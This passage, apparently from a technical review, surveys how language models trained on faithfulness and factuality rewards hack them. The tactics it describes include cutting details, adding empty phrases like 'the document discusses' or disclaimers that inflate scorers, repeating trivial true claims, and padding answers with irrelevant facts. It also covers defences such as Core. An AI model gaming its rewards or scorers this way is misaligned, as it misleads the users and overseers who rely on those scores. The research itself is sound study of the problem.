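Average length doesn't show what the model cut, so Roit and colleagues followed the summaries of 200 articles through training with the strong penalty, saving a version every 4,000 steps. They picked 60 cases in which the classifier's decision had changed between consecutive versions, mostly from not entailed to entailed, and examined by hand what else had changed.

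In 27 of the 60 cases, the model dropped a detail, such as a time, place or reason. It replaced a specific description with a broader one in 13 cases, changed the main claim in 16, and swapped one detail for another in 8. Some cases belong to more than one group. The main event and main participants usually stayed the same.

The losses in the paper's examples vary in importance. One summary said two astronauts had "landed in Florida", and the next version said they had "returned to Earth", which is vaguer but keeps the point of the story. In another pair, the first version said Afghan forces had repelled a Taliban advance on Kunduz, and the later one said only that they had "been battling" insurgents there. The vaguer wording is correct if the article did not report the outcome of the fighting, but otherwise it leaves out something a reader would probably want to know.

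An example of a dropped detail is harder to judge. The earlier version said that police had arrested two people on suspicion of manslaughter after a three-year-old boy died at a water park. The later version left out the suspected offense and gave the boy's age as four. The classifier accepted the later version, but that does not show which part of the earlier one was wrong. Perhaps only the age was wrong, and the model could have corrected it without deleting the reason for the arrests. Or the suspicion of manslaughter may have appeared only in the opening sentence, which XSum removes from the source, in which case the model was right to delete it.

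The reward is ambiguous in the same way because it is one number for the whole summary, so it takes many training samples to identify which words lowered it. If one of two details is wrong, deleting both earns nearly the same reward as deleting only the wrong one, and only the KL penalty favors keeping the correct one. Roit and colleagues note that a scorer based on questions and answers could trace a low score to particular words, but training would be much slower.

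The 27 omissions are probably an undercount, because Roit and colleagues selected only cases in which the classifier's decision changed. This excluded summaries that the classifier accepted both with and without the lost detail, where the omission is most likely to be unnecessary. The analysis also covers only the strong penalty, under which summaries lost less than two tokens on average.

### Smaller models

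To test the effect of scale, Roit and colleagues trained T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters using the same settings. Entailment rose in all three. The two larger models wrote only slightly shorter summaries than before, but the smallest model's summaries shrank to about half the length of the references, or around a dozen words. Summaries that short have room for little beyond the main event, and Roit and colleagues describe the shortening as hacking the reward.

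They offer two possible explanations. A larger model may generalize better, so it can satisfy the entailment reward and still summarize well. Alternatively, because the anchor model is the same size as the model in training, a larger anchor may give lower probabilities to uninformative summaries, which would increase the penalty for writing them.

Whether a given α protects detail can depend on the anchor model. In the two-summary example, the terse summary had a starting probability of 20% and reached 61% at α = 0.2. If a better anchor model gave it a starting probability of only 5%, it would reach 25% under the formula for the best model, and the detailed summary would remain the usual choice.

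Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues came close to testing this explanation in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). They trained a small T5 model on XSum with the same kind of entailment reward, but penalized it for diverging from a model 12 times larger instead of from its own starting point. The small model scored higher on ROUGE-2, a measure of shared word pairs, than a version trained by the method of Roit and colleagues, and its summaries were more consistent with the articles than the larger model's. This fits the idea that a better reference model prevents damage. But the small model was also learning to imitate a better summarizer, which would raise ROUGE-2 anyway, and a ROUGE score does not show whether the summaries kept their length.

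The test-set results also cast some doubt on how firmly the smallest model had collapsed. A 220-million-parameter model trained with α = 0.1 averaged 17.7 tokens per summary, not a dozen. Roit and colleagues say they lowered its temperature to 0.3 because training was unstable, but the collapsed run supposedly had the same temperature and a stronger penalty. They may have evaluated an earlier version of the model. Whatever the reason, the collapse did not occur every time.

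Results for more recent models are mixed on the effect of model size. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained four models to answer questions from retrieved passages, using the share of supported sentences as the reward and the same KL setting for every model. The table shows averages over five question sets, with one training run per model.

| Model | Words before | Words after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
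|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.4 | 83.0 | 4.9% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 103.8 | 59.4 | 5.3% | 43.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.4 | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.6 | 51.0 | 4.3% | 3.2% |

Answers from the smaller Qwen model became 43% shorter and those from the larger one 15% shorter, which agrees with the T5 result. Neither Llama model's answers became much shorter, but the share of text copied from the passages rose by nine percentage points for the smaller model and three for the larger one. A smaller model may therefore be more likely to exploit the reward, but shortening answers is only one way to do so.

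Pham and colleagues also trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model without a penalty. On one set of questions, its answers fell from 74 words to 14. With the penalty, they fell only to 60, but refusals rose from 6% to 15%, and sentences that added nothing to the question rose from 22% to 29%. The penalty is a weak defense against such behavior because it lowers a model's reward for writing what its starting model rarely wrote. The starting model already refused some questions and wrote many empty sentences, so doing both more often reduced the reward only slightly.

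### What the human raters preferred

Roit and colleagues had people rate summaries of 100 XSum articles, with three raters per summary. The raters answered yes-or-no questions about whether each summary was understandable, whether the article supported all of it (attribution), whether it captured a main idea (salience), and whether it included no details beyond the key information (conciseness). Almost every summary was understandable. The table gives the share of yes answers to the other three questions, with margins of error of about five percentage points.

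| Summaries | Attribution | Salience | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |
| Anchor model | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Filtered training data | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Strong penalty | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Weak penalty | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

The model that wrote the shortest summaries got the best ratings on all three questions. It also did much better than the reference summaries. Professional journalists wrote the references, but raters had to compare them with articles missing their opening sentences.

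The gain in attribution is large, but the raters were far stricter than the classifier, which accepted 94.7% of the same model's summaries on the full test set. By majority vote, 39 of the 100 summaries contained something the article did not support. In 28 of these, the problem was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, though the article never gave his job. The classifier accepted most of these additions, perhaps because T5 already associated the person with the job, so the reward could not teach the model to remove them. The shorter summaries therefore still contained invented details, although the model had learned to leave out others that the classifier scored low.

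The gain in conciseness should be interpreted more cautiously. The guidelines required raters to answer no if a summary contained any detail that was not central to the article. Shorter summaries have fewer such details, so this question rewards omission almost by definition.

Only the salience question could penalize an omission. Raters judged whether the summary captured a main idea, not how many of the important facts it included. Going by the guidelines, the summary of the water park accident would get a yes with or without the suspicion of manslaughter. A summary can therefore omit several useful facts and still pass all four questions.

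Still, a low bar does not explain why salience rose by 16 points, since leaving out secondary details should at best keep the answer the same. One likely reason is that the guidelines also told raters to answer no when errors made the main idea unrecoverable, so a model with fewer serious errors would score higher. Raters who had just found a false statement may also have judged the rest of the summary more harshly. Roit and colleagues take the results to mean that faithfulness, salience and conciseness go together in people's perception of quality.

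For XSum, the case that omission was mostly an improvement is fairly strong. A one-sentence summary has room for only a few facts, and nearly three-quarters of the anchor model's sentences contained something unsupported. Readers lose nothing when an invented age or place is removed. The fall in ROUGE-L from 37.6 to 34.8 is poor evidence of lost information, because a summary also loses points for leaving out an unsupported detail that happens to be in the reference. This argument would not apply to a report of several pages, where most details are correct and a reader may need all of them.

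Length makes ratings like these hard to interpret. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* notes that the better length depends on how much a reader values conciseness over coverage. The paper adjusts for length by fitting a statistical model that predicts people's choices from the system that wrote each summary and the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then setting the lengths equal. The system trained on human feedback still beat its supervised baseline at every length examined. Roit and colleagues did not adjust their ratings for length, so some of the preference for the weak-penalty model may be a preference for shorter sentences.

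*mFACE* (2022), a multilingual study, asked people about informativeness. It used an entailment model to filter a summarizer's training data, and the summaries became slightly shorter, with the length ratio falling from 0.93 to 0.87. Attribution rose from 0.44 to 0.52 and informativeness from 0.37 to 0.45. A system that controlled faithfulness through labels produced the shortest summaries, with a ratio of 0.81, and scored lower on both measures than the system trained on filtered data.

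## Raising faithfulness scores with empty, vague or repeated text

The scorer, the starting model and the KL penalty all affect what a trained model writes, so training results alone don't isolate the scorer's effect. Researchers can isolate it by editing texts directly and checking how the score changes. If adding a sentence that carries no information raises the score, the scorer can be exploited that way, even if no model has learned to do so.

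### A phrase that raises the score

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024, revised 2025), Ramprasad and Wallace tried this on six scorers. QuestEval uses questions and answers, and SummaC-Conv is based on entailment. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained specifically to evaluate texts. ChatGPT-DA prompts a general language model, here GPT-4o-mini, to rate how consistent a summary is with its source.

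Ramprasad and Wallace looked for wording that might raise scores regardless of the source. They collected the top-scoring 20% of summaries for each scorer and listed the 100 most distinctive two-word phrases, using a statistic that favors phrases common in some texts but rare across the collection. The list included "the document" and "document discusses", which they combined into "the document discusses". They also wrote a phrase to assert that the summary is faithful, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses", with slightly different wording for each scorer.

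They either replaced a summary with one of the two phrases or added the phrase to its end, which made four manipulations. Neither phrase contains any information from the source, and "the document discusses" is not a complete sentence.

On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, the phrases alone scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries they replaced. Adding a phrase to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15. Ramprasad and Wallace also compared the scores of summaries before and after a person corrected their errors. The corrections raised scores by about as much as adding an empty phrase did, except on SummaC-Conv, where they did not raise scores at all. The gains from the phrases were often larger than the difference in score between summaries by strong models, such as GPT-4, and those by much smaller models.

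In one example, MiniCheck scored a statement that water has a "structural memory" at 0.005, the phrase "The document discusses" at 0.98, and the two together at 0.49. Ramprasad and Wallace describe such examples as cherry-picked, so they help to explain the effect but don't show its typical size. The table shows one example for each of the four scorers, with the average of the two separate scores in the last column.

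| Scorer | Original summary | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score matches the average of the doubtful statement's score and the empty phrase's score. The statement probably scored as badly as before, and the phrase raised the average. The other two combined scores are higher than the average, so the phrase must have had some further effect.

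When Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT-4 add an irrelevant sentence from the source to summaries that contained errors, most scorers raised the score by at least as much as a real correction would. Averaging would also explain this result, because the errors were still there but made up a smaller part of the text.

A general disclaimer can also raise scores. Ramprasad and Wallace tested a disclaimer that the summary reflects one possible understanding and that interpretations may differ, and they conclude that such qualifiers can inflate the scores given by most of the specialized scorers. This is a crude form of hedging, and some later training methods for image description penalize hedging words directly.

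### The prompted judge and its weakness

ChatGPT-DA was the most robust of the six scorers. The added phrases barely changed its ratings, and harmless rewording had little effect on them. It consistently rated corrected summaries higher.

GPT-4o-mini sometimes relied on background knowledge instead of the source when rating summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles that other researchers had altered to support a false claim. A summary that repeated the false claim was therefore faithful, while one that gave the true fact was not. GPT-4o-mini rated the unfaithful summary higher in 3.1% of these cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate. The error is rare, but using these ratings as a reward would train a summarizer to correct its source whenever the source conflicted with the judge's background knowledge. A factuality reward might favor those corrections,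 but a faithfulness reward should penalize them.

Some scorers also seem to rely on surface features. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict human judgments from simple features, such as word overlap, relative length and rough similarity between the summary's sentences and the source's. All six scorers did worse on the summaries that this classifier confidently got wrong. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five scorers on 11 datasets and found that the scorers often disagreed and were biased against heavily paraphrased text. Using scorers with this bias as rewards would favor copying.

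### Obvious and repeated claims

Scorers that extract claims have a different weakness, which is that they can give high scores to text that repeats an obvious fact. Jiang and colleagues asked a language model for an ordinary biography of the French footballer Adil Rami, and FActScore rated 81.5% of its claims as supported. They then asked for something obviously true about Rami, repeated in different words. The model wrote that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and is a player in a football league, and this text scored 100%.

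The model raised its score here by choosing facts that would be true of almost any footballer and by restating the fact it had the highest confidence in. Each restatement counted as another supported claim. Requiring a minimum number of claims would not prevent this because, as *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) points out, the number of claims does not show how informative they are.

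Jiang and colleagues' remedy, Core, sits between the extraction of claims and the check against evidence. It works with any extractor, and it selects the claims that will count towards the score in four steps:

1. An entailment model tests whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from, because extractors sometimes distort what a text says. A set minimum share of the selected claims must pass.
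2. The model compares every pair of claims. If either claim entails the other, Core can select only one of them. Paraphrases entail each other, so a fact counts once however often the text repeats it.
3. Each remaining claim gets a weight for how informative it is.
4. An optimization program chooses the permitted set of claims with the highest total weight.

The third step needs a list of statements that are true of almost anyone or anything in the domain. For biographies, the list includes "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X has some abilities". A second model estimates how probable a claim *c* is, given each statement *h* on the list. The weight is:

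weight(*c*) = the lowest value of −log P(*c* | *h*) for any *h* on the list

A claim with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. If a statement on the list entails a claim, that claim gets a weight just below zero and the program leaves it out.

In the earlier example about the astronaut Michael Collins, "was a pilot" follows from three more specific claims, so the second step can keep only one of the four. If all claims had equal weight, it might keep "was a pilot". Informativeness weights favor the full claim about Apollo 11.

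The weights also block a form of hedging in which a model that is uncertain about a fact asserts every possibility. Suppose a text says that a coin landed heads and tails, and the extractor produces three claims: "heads", "tails" and "heads and tails". If "heads" and "tails" each have a probability of 0.5, their weights add up to about 1.4. The combined claim is much less probable, so its weight is higher. At a probability of 0.01, for example, it would be 4.6. Core then selects the combined claim, which is false, and the text scores zero instead of getting credit for the half that is true.

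In one example, a short text about Rami yields nine claims, eight of them supported, so its precision is 89%. Core keeps four of the claims, three of them supported, and the score falls to 75%. The four still include both "is a football player" and "is a member of a football squad", which most readers would consider nearly the same fact. Core can remove only the repetition that its entailment model detects.

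### How well Core works

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Mistral-7B and the much weaker GPT-2 from 2019, to write trivial or repetitive biographies. They trained the models only on examples of filler, not on a factuality score. The table shows precision for people in their test set.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
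| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

When GPT-2 stated the obvious, its FActScore was 28 points higher than that of Mistral's ordinary biographies. Repetition helped GPT-2 much less, probably because a model has to know at least one true fact about a person to gain from repeating it.

With Core, the ordinary biographies scored higher than the trivial ones again, but the margin depends on the extractor. When Jiang and colleagues extracted claims with a different prompt, which splits text into smaller claims, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 48.3% with Core and its trivial ones 43.6%.

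A second experiment shows how filler can hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took the supported claims from ordinary biographies, made each one false with a probability of 0.5, and merged the results into new biographies. Precision was 47.7%, compared with 54.0% for the originals. Adding six trivial sentences raised precision to 54.2%, and adding ten raised it to 57.0%, although every planted error was still in the text. Adding ten repetitive sentences instead raised it to 56.2%. With Core, the original biographies scored 49.6% and the corrupted ones 41.0%. Ten trivial sentences raised the corrupted ones only to 42.2%.

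These tests show that Core resists the kinds of filler it was designed for, but they are less informative about its effect on text that was not written to inflate the score. On medical questions, Core lowered the score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Those answers may have contained many easy claims that had inflated the score, or Core may have discarded claims that deserved credit. Jiang and colleagues did not compare Core's selections with human judgments because they consider reliable human labels hard to obtain. They also tested Core only as an evaluation metric, not as a reward, and warn that it may not stop every kind of manipulation.

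### Scorer errors and gaps in what is scored

MiniCheck's score of 0.98 for "The document discusses" is an error, because the phrase makes no statement that a source could support. The phrase asserting that a summary is faithful causes a similar error when it follows an unfaithful summary, because the assertion is false. A better scorer can fix such errors, and the prompted judge already avoided most of them.

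FActScore correctly gives the repetitive biography of Adil Rami a perfect score, because he does play football. An error-free scorer would give the same score, so making scorers more accurate cannot solve this problem. It could even make the exploit more reliable, since a trivially true statement would then be certain to pass. Developers can fix the problem only by changing which claims count or by also measuring what the text should have included.

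The irrelevant source sentence in Ramprasad and Wallace's experiment is an example of this gap, since the source does support it. To address filler, they propose a score that prioritizes the source's core content, which goes beyond making the check more accurate.

Omission shows the gap even more clearly. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on Core, had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then remove the most important piece of information from each answer. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the edited answer described his resistance to American and Mexican forces without mentioning the Apache.

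On open-ended questions, the edit reduced the average number of claims from 29 to 20, but FActScore hardly changed, going from 83.62% to 83.58%, because the remaining claims were as well supported as before. Precision calculated only on claims labeled vital also hardly changed, going from 82.7% to 82.9%. Precision is calculated only on the claims present in a response, so it doesn't penalize leaving out a claim, even one that would have had a large weight.

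Core would not solve this problem either. The edited answer about Geronimo contains informative claims that do not repeat one another, which is all Core requires. In the earlier worked example, Core could exclude "The article discusses recent events" if its list of obvious statements covered it, but the summary with only two of the ten key facts would still have perfect precision.

### What later metrics adopted

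Later metrics use parts of the same idea. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for AI search agents, instructs a language model to remove duplicate claims and claims contained in other claims before checking the rest. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) counts repeated units of information only once. On 157 biographies, its scores were closer to human judgments with this step than without it.

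The repetition that TriQua removes often comes from the extractor, not the writer. For instance, if a sentence lists two trophies that a footballer won with a club, the extractor may record twice that he played for the club. TriQua also doesn't weight facts by informativeness, so a biography made of different but obvious facts could still score well. The TriQua paper acknowledges that precision can favor short answers, but leaves out recall because choosing which facts an answer should contain adds subjective judgment. *Beyond Precision* (2026) accepts that subjectivity and measures how many of the important facts in retrieved documents an answer covers.

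Filtering out irrelevant claims can also remove relevant ones. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that VeriScore still credits irrelevant and repeated claims, and added a filter that withholds credit from irrelevant ones. Two of the authors checked a sample by hand. Where they agreed, the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. A reward with such a filter would often penalize a model for relevant content.

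### Whether such texts are realistic

Real summaries do not end with "The document discusses", so a scorer that fails in these experiments may still work well on ordinary summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace anticipate this objection and reply that developers present their scorers as suitable for any document and summary, so it is unclear which inputs would count as too unusual.

Their reply is reasonable as a criticism of how developers describe scorers, but it leaves open whether a model in training would ever discover the phrase. The formula for the best model under a KL penalty suggests that it often would not. Suppose an added sentence raises a summary's score from 0.60 to 0.75, and the formula uses this score in place of the entailment probability. At α = 0.1, the odds of the sentence appearing rise by a factor of (0.75/0.60)⁹, or about 7.5. If the starting model adds the sentence to one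 summary in 10,000, the best model would still add it to fewer than one in 1,000. But if the starting model already adds it to one summary in five, the share would rise to about 65%. The penalty is therefore much better at preventing bizarre phrases than ordinary filler, which is consistent with the rise in empty sentences that Pham and colleagues saw despite the penalty.

Ordinary filler is common even before factuality training. When Amatya and colleagues applied their filter to answers from Llama-3.1-8B without such training, precision fell from 35.1% to 28.3% on biographies and from 61.8% to 49.1% on more general requests. The filter's mistakes exaggerate these drops, but even a fraction of either drop would mean that some of the model's score already comes from true statements that do not address the request. Training could then raise the score by making such statements more frequent,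 and they did become more frequent in some experiments with long answers.

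## Rewarding precision, detail and relevance in long answers (2025)

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied the problem in long answers rather than summaries. Their questions, such as "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?", come without a source document, so the reward measures factuality, using VeriScore to check each claim against web search results. The answers are also much longer than an XSum summary. Their starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, made about 46 claims per answer and got roughly half of them right, so there was plenty of room both to cut claims and to pad the answers.

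They wanted a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Reasoning models of the time tended to make more factual errors than their ordinary counterparts. Across six sets of questions, DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1 also made fewer supported claims (27.0 against 30.7), so the extra errors did not come from giving more detailed answers.

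### Training on the most precise of ten answers

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. For each of about 3,000 questions, the starting model wrote ten answers with reasoning, and the most precise one became a training example. A second stage, described below, trained the model on pairs of answers. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to the starting model's.

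| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Fine-tuned on the most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Then trained on preference pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |

Fine-tuning raised precision by 11 points, but the average answer lost six supported claims, a quarter of the total. One possible cause is that picking the most precise of ten answers favors short ones, even when their individual claims are no more reliable. If every claim has a 50% chance of being right, an answer with two claims is fully correct a quarter of the time, while an answer with twenty is fully correct about once in a million times.

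The prompt that produced the ten answers is another possible cause. It calls for as many specific details as possible, but its two worked examples show how to leave details out. In one, about the Haymarket Riot of 1886, the written reasoning gives both two and six as possible death tolls for an earlier protest, then uses "multiple casualties" instead. It also omits the rally's starting time as too uncertain. These choices are sensible, but a precision score favors the same kind of vagueness and omission. Chen and colleagues did not test the two causes separately.

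### Preference pairs of similar length

The second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the model's probabilities before training. Chen and colleagues again sampled ten answers per question and used the pair with the largest difference in precision if that difference exceeded ten percentage points.

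They also required the two lengths to differ by at most 10%, so a rejected answer of 400 words needed a preferred one of 360 to 440. If no pair qualified, they dropped the question. Without the limit, the preferred answer would usually be the shorter one, because removing false statements shortens a text. DPO could then train the model to write much shorter answers, whether or not the statements it left out were false.

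Matching lengths also changes what the model learns from a pair. If two answers of 400 words each contain 40 claims, the more precise one must contain more supported claims. This fits the rise in supported claims from 17.5 to 25.7, slightly above the starting model's number. Chen and colleagues say the limit helped but give no figures for training without it.

The win rate nevertheless fell from 51.0% to 37.8%. The paper does not describe what was wrong with these answers, but a length limit cannot prevent a model from filling the same space with safer, less useful material, as happened in some of the later experiments.

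### The three-part reward

For the final stage, Chen and colleagues used online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it writes during training. It writes four answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes per answer, too slow for online training, so the team ran its steps in parallel and cut this to under five seconds.

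Write F for the number of supported claims in an answer and T for the total number of claims. The reward is:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ (if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's)

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1 instead. The judge for the third term is the starting model, which writes its own answer and then decides whether that or the answer being scored is better. It is instructed not to check facts, so that the third term measures something other than precision. At μ = 0.1, the judge's approval adds as much to the reward as an increase of 0.1 in the first term, or about ten percentage points of precision.

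A short calculation shows when one more claim is worth adding. If the claim has a probability *p* of being supported, the expected first term changes from F/(T + 1) to (F + *p*)/(T + 2). This is an increase exactly when:

*p* > F/(T + 1)

The break-even probability is therefore the current value of the first term, which is 73% for an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40. Adding a doubtful date would lower the expected reward, but adding a statement that is certain to be true always raises it, even if it is irrelevant to the question.

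The detail term lowers the break-even probability. With the same 30 claims out of 40 and a natural logarithm, it falls to about 72% at λ = 0.01 and 65% at λ = 0.1. A high λ should therefore produce more claims, both supported and unsupported.

### Results for each combination of terms

Chen and colleagues trained the model with five versions of the reward. The table gives averages over the six sets of questions.

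| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
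| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the precision term alone, the model made more supported claims than the starting model and fewer than half as many unsupported ones. But GPT-4o preferred its answers only 43.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reward hacking, with some of the facts less relevant to the question.

Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims. In the answers, Chen and colleagues found more statements that were correct but general and less relevant. Such statements are easy to get right, so they improve both measures. The win rate fell to 36.9%, the lowest in the table, so the judge was not simply favoring long answers.

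Replacing the detail term with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%, but precision was 1.6 points lower and there was one fewer supported claim than with the precision term alone. Chen and colleagues present this as their main model, so their preferred version of the three-part reward uses only the precision and relevance terms. The version with all three terms and a small λ performs almost as well, and they consider either a reasonable choice.

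At λ = 0.1, the model made 88% more supported claims than the starting model, but the win rate fell below 50% again despite the relevance term. Unsupported claims rose to 17.0, as expected from the lower break-even probability. The paper gives no margins of error, so differences of about a point between the versions may be due to chance.

The averages also obscure one suspicious result for the main model. Factory-Hard is a set of difficult questions. On these, the starting model made 7.8 supported claims per answer with a precision of 22.2%, and after training it made 20.2 with a precision of 54.8%. DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 80 times as many parameters, made 10.9 with a precision of 22.3%. Leaving out doubtful claims could explain the higher precision but not the larger number of supported claims, and a small model is unlikely to know twice as much about obscure subjects as a very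 large one. More likely, many of the trained model's claims were easier. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers on this set only 47.1% of the time.

### Why precision alone did not shorten the answers

In their introduction, Chen and colleagues say that optimizing only for factuality made answers much shorter and less detailed, because it is far easier to produce one correct fact than fifty without a mistake. Their table shows the opposite for the precision term. Supported claims rose to 30.0, compared with 23.5 for the starting model and 17.5 after supervised fine-tuning, which preceded reinforcement learning for the main model.

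The 1 in the denominator may explain part of the discrepancy. An answer with a single correct claim scores 0.50, compared with 1 under plain precision (F/T), so the printed reward already discourages very short answers. Amatya and colleagues make the same point about the formula and add that it holds even when λ is zero. The introduction may describe early runs that used plain precision, but this is a guess, since the paper reports no such run.

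The effect is small, which suggests it is only part of the answer. At a precision of 56%, about where the fine-tuned model began, an answer with 30 claims scores 0.542 and one with 60 claims scores 0.551. A single correct claim would score 0.50, so the reward did not favor collapsing to one sentence. But five correct claims would score 0.83, so a short list of the claims the model was most confident in would still have been a large improvement.

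The break-even rule explains the growth better. With a first term of about 0.54, any statement more than 54% likely to be supported raises the expected reward. A model that gets barely half its claims right can still add many such statements, including truisms about the subject and facts it reliably gets right but left out. Plain precision has almost the same threshold, so it can also favor longer answers when the model has many safe statements to add. Whether training shortens or lengthens the text may depend on which change the model produces first.

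The training method could also matter. Choosing the most precise of ten answers favors short answers that happen to be fully correct. Online training compares every answer with the average of its group, so over many samples these answers are offset by short ones that happen to be mostly wrong.

### Correct facts about the wrong subject

An early experiment gives the clearest example of the new exploit. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model answered that he is an immigration attorney, said that specific details about his work were not readily available, and offered a long series of correct facts about immigration law instead. The reader learns only one thing about Wildes, yet the answer has high precision and many supported claims.

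A person would probably call this a refusal with an irrelevant lecture attached, but the first two terms of the reward score it very highly. If it contains 20 claims, all correct, the first term is 20/21, or 0.95. A real attempt at the biography with 20 claims would get 0.25 at the starting model's usual precision of about 26% on biographies. A bare admission of ignorance would get 0 because it contains no claims. Rewarding detail or smoothing the precision makes the lecture score higher than the short refusal, so preventing the model from exploiting the reward with short answers led it to use true statements that do not answer the question.

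The relevance term cannot reverse this ranking. Even if the judge prefers the attempted biography and rejects the lecture, the biography scores 0.35 and the lecture 0.95. The term should work best when the four answers to a question have similar precision, so that 0.1 is enough to change their order. That may be the usual case, which would explain how such a small weight raised the average win rate by 11 points.

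Amatya and colleagues retrained the model without the relevance term and got similar answers. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him, described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. For a humorist called Shaolin, the model wrote about the Shaolin Temple (0.84), and for Rangi Te Kanawa it wrote about the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa instead (0.67). Restoring the relevance term made little difference. The reward still rose with the number of irrelevant true claims, and the judge's approval contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of around 0.3.

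These examples show that the reward favors filler, but not that training made filler more common. Amatya and colleagues found filler in 36% of the retrained model's biographies, at the low end of the range for the methods that write long answers.

The main model's sample answer about Bellevue Hospital shows a useful kind of omission and a milder kind of filler. The starting model's answer included a figure of over 170,000 emergency department visits a year and a made-up founder for the psychiatric ward. The trained model's answer left out both details, kept the statement that the department is among the busiest in New York, and added the hospital's correct address. However, it gave the address and the founding date twice each, and included the statement that Bellevue, "like many healthcare facilities", had responded to the COVID-19 pandemic. A relevance judge is unlikely to reject such sentences,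 since they are at least about the hospital.

### Replications and missing human ratings

Other researchers have had mixed results with this kind of reward, and the benefit seems to depend on the starting model. *Only Say What You Know* used a VeriScore reward as a baseline for its own method and measured the F1 of precision and recall on five sets of questions. Llama-3.1-8B, the model Chen and colleagues used, improved from 61.5 to 68.0, and Qwen3-14B from 67.5 to 69.2. Two smaller Qwen models got slightly worse, one going from 60.6 to 59.9 and the other from 65.6 to 65.2.

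The paper's own method makes omission an explicit step. The model labels each part of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and writes the answer mainly from the reliable parts. Answers from Qwen3-14B became 61% shorter, but F1 rose to 73.1, so some of the text had evidently contributed little to precision or recall. However, recall as measured here stops rising once an answer reaches a target number of supported claims, so cutting true claims beyond that number doesn't lower it.

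Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the large gains, but they trained for only 400 steps, about 11% of the original run, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their result is therefore weak evidence of what a full run would do. On biographies, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. On more general requests, precision rose from 61.9% to 64.7% while supported claims fell from 20.0 to 18.1. The formula's built-in preference for longer answers was evidently too weak to prevent this small loss of detail.

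They also tested the model on short questions, where the supervised stage had a larger effect than reinforcement learning. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the supervised stage raised the share of questions the model declined from 11% to 37% and cut accuracy from 42% to 24%. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, it lowered the share declined from 81% to 42%. Reinforcement learning then changed these figures by about a percentage point or less.

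Chen and colleagues report no human evaluation. They used VeriScore for both the training signal and the factual results, although different language models extracted and checked the claims in the final evaluation. The win rates come from GPT-4o. They did not ask readers whether the longer answers were more useful, or count how many of the additional claims were irrelevant.

Amatya and colleagues' hand check of 300 claims fills part of this gap. Where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Most of the credit in the reward therefore goes to supported claims. But training with such a scorer also penalizes a fair number of true claims, probably including specific ones for which the search found no good evidence. This further pushes the model toward general statements.

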